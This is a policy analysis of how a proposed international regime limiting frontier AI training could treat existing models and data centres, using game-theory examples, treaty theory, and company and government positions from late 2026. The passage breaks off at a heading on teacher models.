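# What an International Regime on Frontier AI Training Would Do With Existing Models and Data Centres

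## What a regime over AI training would cover, and why existing models are a problem for it

A regime on frontier AI training is a set of international rules on how developers may train the most capable AI models, together with a body that applies them. The rules cover frontier training runs, meaning runs large or advanced enough to produce a model near or beyond the best existing ones. Some supporters fear that a developer will build a system nobody can control, while others worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons or a war between rival states.

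A few companies already have leading models and very large data centres, so whoever writes the rules has to specify what happens to those models and facilities. An incumbent is one of these companies or its home state. The cut-off date separates existing models and facilities from new ones.

No binding regime of this kind existed in early December 2026, although heads of government were discussing the subject. In September, 22 political leaders called for control of frontier models, but their statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The same month, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed an accord. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* interprets it as putting no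 legal obligation on any of them. The United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Trump said that he and President Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but neither side had announced what these would contain or when talks would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General asked states to create a framework for managing AI risks by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

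The regime exists only as proposals, which fall roughly into four families. A halt forbids work towards more capable systems until people know how to build them safely; Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June 2026, argues for one. A compute cap limits the amount of computation in any single training run, and the parties can raise the limit later. Finke (2026) analyses this model in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A single joint project moves frontier training into one programme that several governments share, an idea Belfield (2024) develops in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Company-led limits are thresholds that developers agree among themselves, such as those OpenAI proposed on 30 November, which A News described in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

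The families overlap. The most detailed text for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses a very low compute cap as one of its main tools. It is a November 2025 draft agreement from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. How low a cap should be is unsettled. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and the caps in those that name one differ by a factor of a thousand.

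### How developers make and run a model

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers start with weights that do nothing useful, feed enormous quantities of text and other data through the network, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights repeatedly to improve its predictions. This first, general stage is called pre-training. Its size is measured by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a two followed by 25 zeros), roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, an earlier model in the same series.

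Post-training comes next. The developer trains the pre-trained weights further, usually with far less data, to make the model follow instructions, write software or reason through long problems. Post-training changes the weights too, and a developer can repeat the process for as long as it keeps the model.

Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it, which leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run inference, and can also post-train the copy.

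Each stage needs specialised chips, and frontier pre-training needs at least thousands of them, in data centres with enough power and cooling to run them. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier run takes up a large part of a company's computing power for several months. Very few firms make the equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the process depends on. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

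Inference and training use the same chips. A data centre that serves customers today can train a new model next month, so an inspector needs some way to examine the workload to tell whether the data centre is training models or running them.

### What a rule can attach to

Drafters can apply a rule to training runs, model weights, facilities, chips, uses or research, and "existing" means something different for each.

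Rules on training runs are the most common because, as Belfield notes, governments can calculate how much computation a run will use before it starts, but often discover what a model can do only after it has been trained. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. But no rule can forbid a run that has already ended. A run still in progress on the cut-off date is also a problem, since the developer may have spent months on it and need only a few more weeks.

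A model's weights remain after the training run ends, and a rule might require the holder to guard, register or delete them. The line between existing and new models is blurred, because developers continue post-training their models after release, and at some point an old model has effectively become a new one. Scher and colleagues address this by counting any training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, which has its own, lower ceiling.

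The MIRI draft would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored site. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of that size, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. The threshold limits how fast an unmonitored cluster could train a model. Sixteen H100s together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and longer in practice, because real training never runs at full speed.

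An existing facility could be running, half built, or only a fenced site with a permit. According to figures Finke cites, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months, so many sites would be under construction on almost any cut-off date. Owners can also install new chips in old buildings.

For the chips themselves, the natural test is the date of manufacture. Koopmanschap and Barten separate new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory onwards, from existing ones, most of which would enter a regime because their owners declare them. The research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the company that owns them. The company that owns a chip may also not be the one using it. Before new American restrictions in November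 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that Chinese developers would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, as reported in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A rule that exempts "China's existing facilities" would not cover those rented data centres, while one that exempts "facilities Chinese companies use" would cover buildings in other countries.

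A rule on use restricts what people do with a model and leaves the model itself alone. Mandatory testing before release is one example. Another is Trump and Xi's understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, which the US Treasury Secretary described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Under a rule on use, an "existing" model is one already in service. A model that its developer finished last spring and has kept in-house therefore counts as existing if the rule is based on weights, but as new if it is based on release.

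Research is the hardest of these to regulate from a set date, because a government can forbid new work on training methods but can't remove what researchers have published or already know. Some drafters want research rules anyway, because a compute cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is more than GPT-4's training used.

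### The dilemma of A and B

In a hypothetical case, two developers, A and B, are in rival states. When the rules begin, A has the best model in the world and B is six months behind. That gap is close to published estimates of the gap between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Finke assumes a lead of around seven months.

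Suppose A's model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the regime caps all new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the regime exempts A's model, A can keep selling it, but B is barred from the training run that would match it. B would otherwise have caught up with A's current position in six months, so the rules turn a temporary disadvantage into a lasting one.

If methods keep improving threefold a year, B could make up the hundredfold difference in a little over four years without breaking the cap. But A can apply the same improvements to its own model, to the extent that the rules allow post-training. If the regime also restricts research, as the MIRI draft does, most of that improvement stops for both of them and the gap stays roughly the same.

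So B has reason to refuse, and probably also to suspect A's motives for supporting the rules. Such suspicion already exists. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

Suppose instead that the regime covers A's model on the same terms as a new one. Training the model took a hundred times the permitted computation, so A would have to withdraw it. By joining, A would give up the model, the income and its lead in exchange for an assurance that B and everyone else will stop as well. A party joins only if it expects to do better inside the regime than outside, which is called the participation condition. For A, that depends on how dangerous it believes the race to be.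 Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American technological lead. They think the risk of carrying on is worse, but say the political will to act on that view does not yet exist.

Leaders in other fields have been slow to make this kind of trade. A reader commenting on a treaty proposal by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, pointed to the difficulty of getting large economies to accept meaningful limits on carbon. The comparison is loose because cutting emissions doesn't usually give a rival a military advantage. If anything, that difference makes A's case harder.

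The regime has to include both developers. If A stays out, the most advanced training in the world continues outside the rules. A can also expect to lose its lead within months if it joins without B.

The same dilemma is somewhat worse for data centres. An exempt model's advantage shrinks as others find better methods, but an exempt data centre can keep producing new models for years unless another rule limits what its owner runs there.

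### Four ways to treat what A already has

Exclusion leaves A's model or data centre outside the regime, with no duties. Grandfathering covers it on easier terms than a new one would get. A might go on serving customers, for example, but have to report any retraining. Joint control gives several governments, perhaps including B's, a share in its ownership or a veto over what A does with it. Phased coverage applies the rules to A's model or data centre later than to others, on a date the parties fix in advance.

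Exclusion and grandfathering can look identical from outside, because under both of them A's model keeps running the day after the rules begin. But grandfathering leaves A with obligations. An inspector can ask the owner of a grandfathered data centre what its chips are doing, but has no such authority over an excluded one. Phased coverage may also look like either at first, but it sets a fixed date when coverage changes. A regime could also treat A's assets differently, for example by grandfathering the weights and placing the data centre under joint control.

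## Who has to join, and how the regime's scope changes their reasons

In the participation condition, what A expects outside the regime depends on whether B has joined and on how members treat a state that stays out. What A expects inside depends on the regime's scope, which here means the share of existing models and facilities that the rules cover. Drafters choose the scope, so it is the obvious thing to change when a government hesitates, but a change that makes A more willing to join tends to make B less willing.

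### A worked example with two parties

Invented numbers make the conflict easier to see. Suppose there are two parties, a leader that owns most of the existing systems and a follower that owns few. Let s be the share of existing systems that the regime exempts, from 0 (everything covered) to 1 (everything exempt). Either both parties join, or the regime fails and the race goes on, which each of them scores as zero. Their gains from joining are:

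Leader: 6(1 − s/2) − 8(1 − s) = 5s − 2

Follower: 6(1 − s/2) − 2 − 4s = 4 − 7s

The 6 is the value each party puts on the safety it would get from full coverage. Exemptions reduce that value, which is multiplied by (1 − s/2), a factor that falls from 1 to one half as s rises. This assumes that half of the danger comes from existing systems and half from systems nobody has built yet.

The leader loses 8(1 − s), which is 8 with no exemptions and zero when everything is exempt. This term represents the income, military advantage and head start it gives up when the rules apply to what it already has. The follower loses a fixed 2 because it has to cancel training runs and admit inspectors. Its last term, 4s, is the harm of staying behind a rival that keeps its exempt systems while the rules stop anyone from matching them.

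If the regime covers everything, the follower gains 4 and the leader loses 2, so the leader stays out. If it exempts everything, the leader gains 3 and the follower loses 3. The leader is willing to join once the exempt share, s, reaches 0.40, and the follower drops out when s passes 4/7, or about 0.57. A deal is possible between those two values. At s = 0.5, for instance, each party gains 0.5.

The deal is fragile, though. If the follower fears its rival's exempt systems twice as much, the last term in its gain becomes 8s and the total becomes 4 − 11s. It then refuses any exemption above 0.36, while the leader still wants at least 0.40, so no value of s satisfies both.

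Full coverage can still work in both cases if someone pays the leader. At s = 0, the regime leaves the leader 2 worse off and the follower 4 better off, so any payment between 2 and 4 from the follower to the leader leaves both better off. The follower's fear doesn't change this, because it only applies when something is exempt.

Winning the leader over with a payment also leaves the follower better off than raising s would. Raising s by 0.1 gives the leader 0.5, but the follower loses 0.7, or 1.1 if it is the more fearful kind. If the follower hands over 0.5 directly, it loses only 0.5. Trade concessions or security guarantees might do instead of money. But the leader must be able to rely on the payment. Once the leader has withdrawn its models, the follower has less reason to keep paying, so the leader will want everything up front and the follower will prefer instalments.

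All of this depends on how much the parties value safety. The table replaces the 6 with other values and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Value of full coverage to each party | Smallest s the leader accepts | Largest s the follower accepts, if its harm is 4s | Largest s the follower accepts, if its harm is 8s | Payment that makes s = 0 work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 | exactly 3 |
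| 6 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 2 to 4 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 1 to 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | none needed |

Raising the safety benefit from 6 to 7 makes a deal possible even with the fearful follower. At 8, the leader joins without an exemption or payment. Supporters of a halt in effect assume a value far above 8, since they expect the race to end in human extinction. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary scores the safety benefit at zero, so it has no reason to join, whatever exemption it is offered.

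The example also assumes that both parties keep their word. Suppose the leader thinks there is an 80% chance that the follower will, and that cheating would wipe out the safety benefit. The leader's expected safety benefit then falls from 6 to 4.8, so the leader needs s to be at least 0.57, which is also the most the follower will accept. If the leader trusts the follower any less, no exemption is acceptable to both.

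A fuller model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, allows one side to pause while the other races. As summarised in The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the model has four variables: the gap between the two sides, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Depending on these variables, both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the follower races. Increasing the winner's advantage reduces the room for agreement more than any other change. The follower stops racing if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its chip supply is cut.

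That last result is somewhat doubtful, because a follower without chips cannot sprint, whatever it believes. Several proposals for a regime depend on this constraint.

### What the theory of treaties adds

Economists who study environmental treaties have worked on a harder version of the problem, with many countries. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no court can make a state join a treaty or stay in one. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

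In a simple version of this model, identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut helps every country equally, and each further unit costs the country making it more than the one before. Members choose the cuts that are best for the group as a whole, so when one leaves, the others cut less. A member of a group of k countries does at least as well by staying only if k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, which is false when k is greater than 3. With four or more members, a country that leaves saves more by cutting less itself than it loses from the others cutting less. Other versions of the model allow larger treaties, but mainly where cooperation adds little to what countries would have done alone.

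Barrett's model has a great many identical countries, whereas two states have most of the leading AI developers. This difference partly helps. A stable group of three countries would be too small to protect the climate, but it might be enough to regulate frontier training, depending on which three joined.

Free-riding also works differently than it does under a climate treaty, where a country that stays out still benefits from everyone else's emissions cuts. If the danger from AI is a system that nobody can control, a state that stays out and builds one is harmed along with everyone else. Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) separates problems that depend on total effort from those that depend on the weakest participant, such as eradicating a disease, and loss of control looks more like the latter. If governments believe this, each has a reason to join as long as the others do. If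 they instead fear a rival with better weapons, a state can gain an advantage by staying out, and the pessimistic calculation applies again. Governments seem to fear both, and outsiders can't easily measure in what proportion.

A regime's effect depends on how much it changes its members' behaviour as well as on who joins. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with most treaties most of the time because many treaties require little. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. An exemption for existing systems trades depth for membership, since at s = 1 the leader signs without changing anything about what it already runs.

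The same three authors suggested a way round this in 1998. A treaty can begin with the few states that want deep cooperation and admit others later, once their views have moved closer to the founders'. This seems unlikely to work for frontier training. Few of the governments keenest on limits have frontier developers, so a treaty among them could set very strict rules and restrict almost nobody.

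In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal set out conjectures about how states design agreements. Where cheating is the main worry, they expect a narrower membership, because a club can keep out those who won't contribute. Where the main dispute is over who gets what, they expect a wider one. They expect scope, meaning the range of issues an agreement covers, to widen in both situations, because a state that loses on one issue can win on another. Frontier training has both problems badly, so the conjectures conflict on membership but clearly favour adding issues. In the worked example, a regime that covered chip exports and tariffs as well as training would give the follower something to offer in exchange.

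### The states and developers a regime needs

The United States and China come first, because they are in the position of A and B and neither is likely to stop without the other.

The regime next needs the places that make chips, because they control how much computing power outsiders can get. These include Taiwan, home of TSMC; the Netherlands, home of ASML; the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips; and South Korea. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron dominate the market for the high-speed memory the chips need. In a post on countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI argues that if all these places and China joined, it would be virtually impossible for anybody else to make state-of-the-art hardware. An outsider's existing chips would also wear out and become outdated.

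Taiwan poses a legal difficulty because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and objects to its joining treaties as a state. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and a regime could use a similar arrangement.

Some of these countries already work together, but for other purposes. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and India, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration covers theft, smuggling and economic coercion. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is among the partners. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed groupings.

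Smaller states matter more as places that could host AI development than for what they could train today. According to MIRI, members would have to monitor each country outside the regime, and developers could move their research or staff there. Firms in those countries could undercut regulated competitors, who would then lobby their own governments against joining. MIRI proposes offering newcomers access to members' computing power, and giving poorer states technical help and a contribution towards their costs. States that stay out would lose access to chips and have their AI services blocked. A state that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, the destruction of its hardware.

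These inducements suit a middle-sized country that depends on trade with the founders, but they do little for the founders. The United States and China would share their own computing power and pay for the early monitoring, and nobody could sanction either of them into joining without suffering badly too. So in MIRI's plan the leader's only reward is safety, which puts the plan in the bottom row of the table. Barrett and others attribute much of the ozone treaty's success in attracting members to its trade measures against non-parties, but such measures have never been needed against two economies of this size at once.

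Companies cannot be parties to a treaty in the ordinary sense, but their governments can hardly do without their cooperation, because the companies hold the weights, know how the training works, and can lobby against ratification.

The regime has to win over developers of open-weight models before they release a model. Anyone can download these models, so their developers can't withdraw them if the rules change, as a company that keeps its weights private could. Many of these developers are Chinese. President Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, and Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If its developers stopped publishing their weights, China would lose influence as well as sales, so the follower's flat cost of 2 looks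 rather low.

### What the companies have accepted

Leading American developers signed two declarations on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, and several of their executives have taken positions on limiting development.

| Company | White House Accord | Paris Call | Position on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | signed | signed | chief executive wants laws that slow development; opposes a pause |
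| OpenAI | signed | signed | leaders propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability |
| Google | signed | did not sign | head of Google DeepMind endorsed the call to slow down |
| xAI | signed | did not sign | head endorsed the call to slow down |
| Meta | signed | did not sign | chief AI officer has warned about losing control |
| Microsoft | did not sign | signed | president joined the Paris talks |

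Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord calls for four layers of control: a company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

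The accord has no cut-off date. Its controls apply to deployment as well as training, so they cover models already in service in the same way as new ones. In the terms of the example, the companies accepted s = 0, which they could do because the cost of coverage was far below 8. None of the four layers restricts how much a company may train or requires it to withdraw anything, and Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators even closer access earlier that month. This is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom meant by a shallow agreement.

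Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it refers only vaguely to possible later laws. The signatories disagreed about where it should lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it as "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies taking responsibility for safety.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting that President Macron hosted. Ten companies signed, including Mistral and Hugging Face, both prominent in open-weight AI. Six countries also signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The Dutch signature matters most for a training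 regime because ASML is based in the Netherlands.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the parties set no shared limit on risk. The burden of the commitments therefore does not easily explain why Google and Meta did not join. They may have objected to the forum or preferred to follow their own government, but both explanations are guesses.

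Some of the pressure for a deeper regime has come from employees. In July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. The letter doesn't bind their employers, but few people have the skills for this work, and a company that loses them falls behind. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues took the letter seriously but were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They also said that any measure should avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious developers and countries, which is close to a condition for those developers and countries to join.

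Amodei went further than the accord in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The New Indian Express reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, endorsed the essay within two days. Endorsing it commits them to little, and Amodei was careful to distinguish pacing from halting. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not make developers lose their commercial advantage or the United States lose its lead.

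*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law instead. The law would include risk assessments, audits and a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor. Amodei also wants the government to have the authority to stop the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed company-led limits, with the ability to predict text as a possible measure.

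Anthropic made a sacrifice alongside its proposals. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the company postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November until at least January. Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had recently announced delays as well. Anthropic's shares rose about 10% that day, which suggests investors did not mind, though the shares were also recovering from a fall the week before.

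None of these companies has offered to withdraw an existing model or to put a data centre it already owns under foreign inspection. Their proposals mostly concern what happens next, which in the example means a high s. Their approach to China moves the numbers further in the same direction. Amodei wants to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China while the democracies slow down. This lowers the risk of joining for an American leader, but a Chinese follower would have to accept limits while its rival keeps both its existing systems and its better supply of chips. That is roughly the case where the harm is 8s and no exemption works.

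### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law makes it dangerous for companies to agree to slow down without waiting for governments, even if they are all willing. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a promise among rival developers to train less or release later could look a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

A good motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that a defendant cannot justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who defended a joint slowdown on the ground that racing is unsafe would be making a fairly similar argument, though no court has ruled on such a slowdown.

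Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and he has asked for an antitrust waiver. Without one, the companies can still fairly safely lobby together for a law, since American courts protect joint petitions to government, or slow down individually, as Anthropic has. It is legally risky for one company to make its delay conditional on another's, but that is the promise each of them most needs, for the same reason that A won't stop unless B does.

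A Justice Department letter saying it does not intend to sue would help only a little, because customers and competitors could still sue. An act of Congress could protect the companies properly. Even then, a company that sells in Europe would have to consider European competition law.

Antitrust law is mostly an obstacle to limits that companies agree on among themselves. Under a treaty, each government would impose the limits on its own developers by law, so the developers would not need to agree with one another. Companies that want a slowdown therefore have a reason to prefer a government regime, provided their governments want one.

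### What the two main governments have accepted

The American government has accepted much less than its companies have. In September, Trump called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS. Before his summit with Xi that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

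Trump's tone softened a little in November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). That loss is the leader's cost term, expressed in dollars. On the same trip he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), which would presumably include a binding regime with its own inspectors.

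Bessent's argument is about security more than money. He says that Chinese models are the source of AI-based cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American developers to stay at the frontier. On this view, limiting American training would remove that defence, and joining might even reduce safety. The Straits Times reported that the administration has also been tightening its limits on chips and on rented computing power abroad.

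In public, China is friendlier to international rules but hostile to the American terms for them. Xi has called for a global framework for AI governance among developing countries, and said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control. When Amodei's first essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry separately accused the United States of seeking to monopolise the AI industry.

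Beijing complains about being held behind, which is the last term in the follower's calculation. So far it has made that complaint only about export controls, and nobody has yet proposed to it directly that a treaty should exempt American models. Its statements leave open whether it would accept a cap on its own training. It may also be exaggerating some of its grievance, since a follower gains by doing so if the result is a smaller exemption for the leader.

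Talks between the two governments have dealt with less demanding matters. Besides agreeing on the incident channel, they set up a regular dialogue on AI at the September summit, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In mid-November the channel was still not working, and the two sides communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. At the meeting they reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but it does not appear in any written statement.

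None of this requires either side to give up a model, a chip or a planned training run, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a deeper proposal. But it gives them officials who know each other and a reason to keep meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The two countries also have a joint Board of Trade, which has agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. If one side ever had to compensate the other for joining a regime, trade concessions would be an obvious way to do it.

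Other governments fall in between. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the Paris discussion and wants to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states might oversee models differently. Neither country was among the six that signed.

Domestic politics could also change American policy. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections, and four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if these slow development, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But a president can veto a bill, and overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The president has even more control over treaties, because the Senate can approve one by a two-thirds vote but cannot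 negotiate one or ratify it over his objection. With enough votes, Congress could therefore limit American training despite a veto, but it would have no means of binding China.

Tighter chip controls are one of the few measures that already have bipartisan support. Wiblin thinks they would strengthen the American position in any treaty talks, and Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead partly for leverage. They may be right that a weaker follower has to accept worse terms. But if Beijing takes the controls as proof that the United States means to keep it behind, it will also expect more harm from any system the regime exempts.

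## What a model trained before the cut-off can still do

In the worked example, the follower's fear of exempt systems was a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how much those systems can improve after the cut-off date. If an owner can keep improving an exempt model without repeating its initial training run, the exemption also covers abilities nobody has seen yet, and B has to take those into account before it signs.

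*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures improvements made to a model after its initial training by how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques it surveys were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than twentyfold, while any further training typically used under 1% of the computation of the original run. These figures come from particular benchmarks, and the gains don't simply multiply when a developer combines several techniques.

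### Post-training

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published unusually full figures on post-training. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues took a pre-trained model and gave it many mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

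R1's post-training took about 147,000 chip-hours in total, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million DeepSeek had used to train the underlying model. Scher and colleagues put R1's total at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming a chip-hour delivered the same amount of computation in both stages, which is only roughly true, the post-training used some 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about double the 10²³ FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow for further training of an existing model. That limit would have ruled out this run, but perhaps not one that used less compute and kept much of the benefit.

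Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original versions solved more problems when given many attempts. If that holds generally, pre-training sets a limit that post-training cannot raise, and an exempt model would eventually stop improving. But the experiments used fairly small open models, so they are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

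### More computation for each answer

Running a model for longer can also improve its results. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an open DeepSeek model a set of real software faults to repair. It repaired 15.9% of them with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one repair worked for 56% of the faults, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Automatic tests identified the repairs that worked. For problems without such a test, someone has to find the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones, and the usual methods for doing so, such as taking the most common answer, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

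Additional computation at inference also brings diminishing returns. When OpenAI's o3 model took a test of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI in December 2024, using 172 times as much computation raised its score from 75.7% to 87.5%. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that, on some tasks, ten to a hundred times more inference computation can replace about a tenfold increase in training computation. The owner of an exempt model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore sometimes match a model trained with 10²⁶, but would pay far more for each answer.

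More chips also allow a developer to run more copies of a model at once. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. (An agent is a model set up with software to carry out a task over many steps.) Each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI introduced new models during those months, so better models explain part of the growth. But a company with a fixed model could also run more copies if it had the chips. Exempting a model therefore benefits its owner more if the owner's data centres are exempt too.

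### Better tools and agent software

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of tools by changing only the software around the model, GPT-4 Turbo. With an ordinary command line, the model repaired 11% of the faults in the set that Brown and colleagues used. It repaired 18% when given commands designed for a language model, including a viewer that shows a limited part of a file and an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors.

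This kind of improvement uses no training computation, so a compute cap doesn't affect it. Customers and hobbyists can make it as well as owners, and they already write agent software for models whose weights they have never had. A regime could try to restrict such work as research, but much of it is ordinary programming, and it would be hard to define what the law forbids.

### A teacher for smaller models

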